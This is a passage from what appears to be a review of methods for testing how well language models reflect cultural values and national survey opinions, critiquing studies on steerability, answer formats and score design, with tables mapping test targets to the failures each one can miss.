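They also tested preferences indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged 600 pairs of them. Telling a model to explain itself before rating the letters greatly changed its preference between long-term and short-term styles (an effect of 0.770, on ratings from −1 to 1) but hardly affected its preference between styles that accept or reject unequal power (0.015). Some of the other prompt changes were less trivial than the researchers suggest. They had models judge the letters as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach, who might reasonably want different things from a letter.

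**Extrapolation** means inferring a model's alignment on some issues from its alignment on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's later dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. This was also true of the human data, so the problem is not specific to models. A researcher who finds a model close to Japan on individualism should therefore not assume that it is close to Japan on anything else.

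**Steerability** means that a prompt can make a model take on a particular culture's views. The researchers told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people from different countries. A prompt optimised with examples lowered the ratio to 1.94, so people from different countries were still closer to each other than to the models.

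The ratios may exaggerate the failure. GlobalOpinionQA contains only national totals, so each country's position is presumably an average. Averages tend to lie near the middle of a scale, while a model that has to choose one option is often closer to an end. If 55% say yes in one country and 60% in another, the countries are 0.05 apart, but a model that correctly answers yes for both is 0.45 from the first and 0.40 from the second.

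Khan and colleagues also show how easily a test's design can create a finding. In earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries, and it appeared to value some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also saw unequal values when they offered four degrees of preference without a neutral option. When they included a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Both results show how the model behaves, so it is probably wrong to ask which one reveals its "real" values, but reporting only one would be misleading.

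Their evidence concerns older models, and they don't claim that every survey-based test is worthless. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to break their own results. Eriksson and colleagues did much of this. They registered their prediction that models would understate differences before testing three of the four models. They then reworded the question and changed the scale, and all 12 combinations of model and prompt still understated the differences. They also found that a missing space in their main prompt had produced phrases like "ofargue at a party". When they repeated part of the study without the mistake, the results hardly changed. These checks make their main finding much more reliable than a score based on one wording.

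### Multiple choice and free answers

People rarely ask models multiple-choice questions, so some researchers have compared multiple-choice answers with free text. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models to answer ten World Values Survey questions as people from Bangladesh, Germany and the United States. The models chose from the usual options, chose from the same options in reverse order, took a position in their own words, or wrote whatever they liked. GPT-4o then matched the free-text answers to the survey's options, and its matches agreed with the researchers' own in about 96% of the cases they checked.

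With English prompts and partial credit for near misses, one of the two free formats gave the best score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. The normal multiple-choice format was best in two and the reversed one in three. Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with cultures when they don't have to choose from fixed options. The evidence is thin, because two of the four formats were free, so chance alone would put one of them first about half the time, and would do so in 10 or more of 15 combinations about 15% of the time.

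The study is better evidence that the format matters. When the researchers reversed the options, GPT-4's score for the United States dropped from 73.9 to 49.4. With ten questions, a few changed answers are enough to cause that drop. Another layout could easily change how models rank on such a test.

Kabir and colleagues still scored one answer at a time, whereas Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used free text to obtain a distribution of answers. Prompting in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, they asked models to imagine surveying random people on a topic and write down the replies. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with surveys from the countries where people speak the prompt's language.

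The models' simulated surveys were less consistent with each other than repeated samples from the real survey data, in which the shares in favour correlate at 0.66 to 0.84 from one sample to the next. Being better at a language did not reliably make a model better at representing that language's speakers. It helped among Google's Gemma models, but not among OpenAI's models outside English.

Even a good result on this test would be hard to interpret, because opinions correlate at 0.7 to 0.95 between most of the countries studied. A model could give American opinions in Danish and still score fairly well for Denmark. The within-society correlations in the Global Study of Everyday Norms look impressive for the same reason.

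Free text also does not necessarily reveal more of what is distinctive about a model. *CultureForest* (2026) ranked countries by how well each model handled their norms, and the rankings were more alike across models when the models wrote open-ended answers than when the format constrained them. If models share a bias towards certain countries, free text may bring it out more strongly.

### One model, several results

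The four example questions show how a model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a model has learned the national percentages perfectly but has learned nothing about the districts, so it predicts that 55% will say yes to Q3 in both the north and the south. It also predicts that people expect their neighbours to share the majority's private view.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Modal answer for the country | right on all four questions |
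| National percentages, if the model states them | exact on all four |
| National percentages, estimated from its answers at temperature 0 | off by 8 points on Q1 and 45 on each of the others |
| Percentages in each district | exact on Q1, Q2 and Q4, off by 35 points on Q3 |
| Size of the difference between districts on Q3 | 0 points instead of 70 |
| What people expect most others to say on Q4 | wrong |

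Someone looking at the first two rows would conclude that this model represents the country very well, while someone looking at the fifth would conclude that it leaves out the south. If the model had the two districts reversed, it would be wrong about both but would still get the size of the difference between them exactly right.

A score is therefore informative only if we know which target it is meant to check. The next table lists, for each target, the theory of culture that supports it, the data and score that suit it, and a failure that could go unnoticed. For each target, test designers also have to decide whether the data should record personal values or perceived norms.

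| Target | Theory of culture behind it | Human data it needs | Score that fits it | Failure that leaves the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | Shared view, with disagreement as error | The most common answer in a representative sample | Share of questions on which the model gives that answer | The model treats Q1 (92%) and Q2 (55%) as equally settled |
| Response distribution | Distributed view | The share of people who give each answer, in total and by group | Distance between the model's shares and people's, for each group | The model has the wrong idea of which answers go together in the same person |
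| Consensus key | Shared view, with knowledge spread unevenly; several keys bring it closer to the distributed view | Each person's answers to many questions on one subject | Share of the key that the model reproduces, once the people's answers have passed the test of fit | The key itself treats firm dissent as guessing, as it would on Q2 |
| Flags on contested questions | Distributed view | Shares by group, plus what people expect of others | Share of questions that the model correctly flags or leaves unflagged, and the error in the percentages it states | People hid their dissent from the survey, so the model and the data miss the same division |
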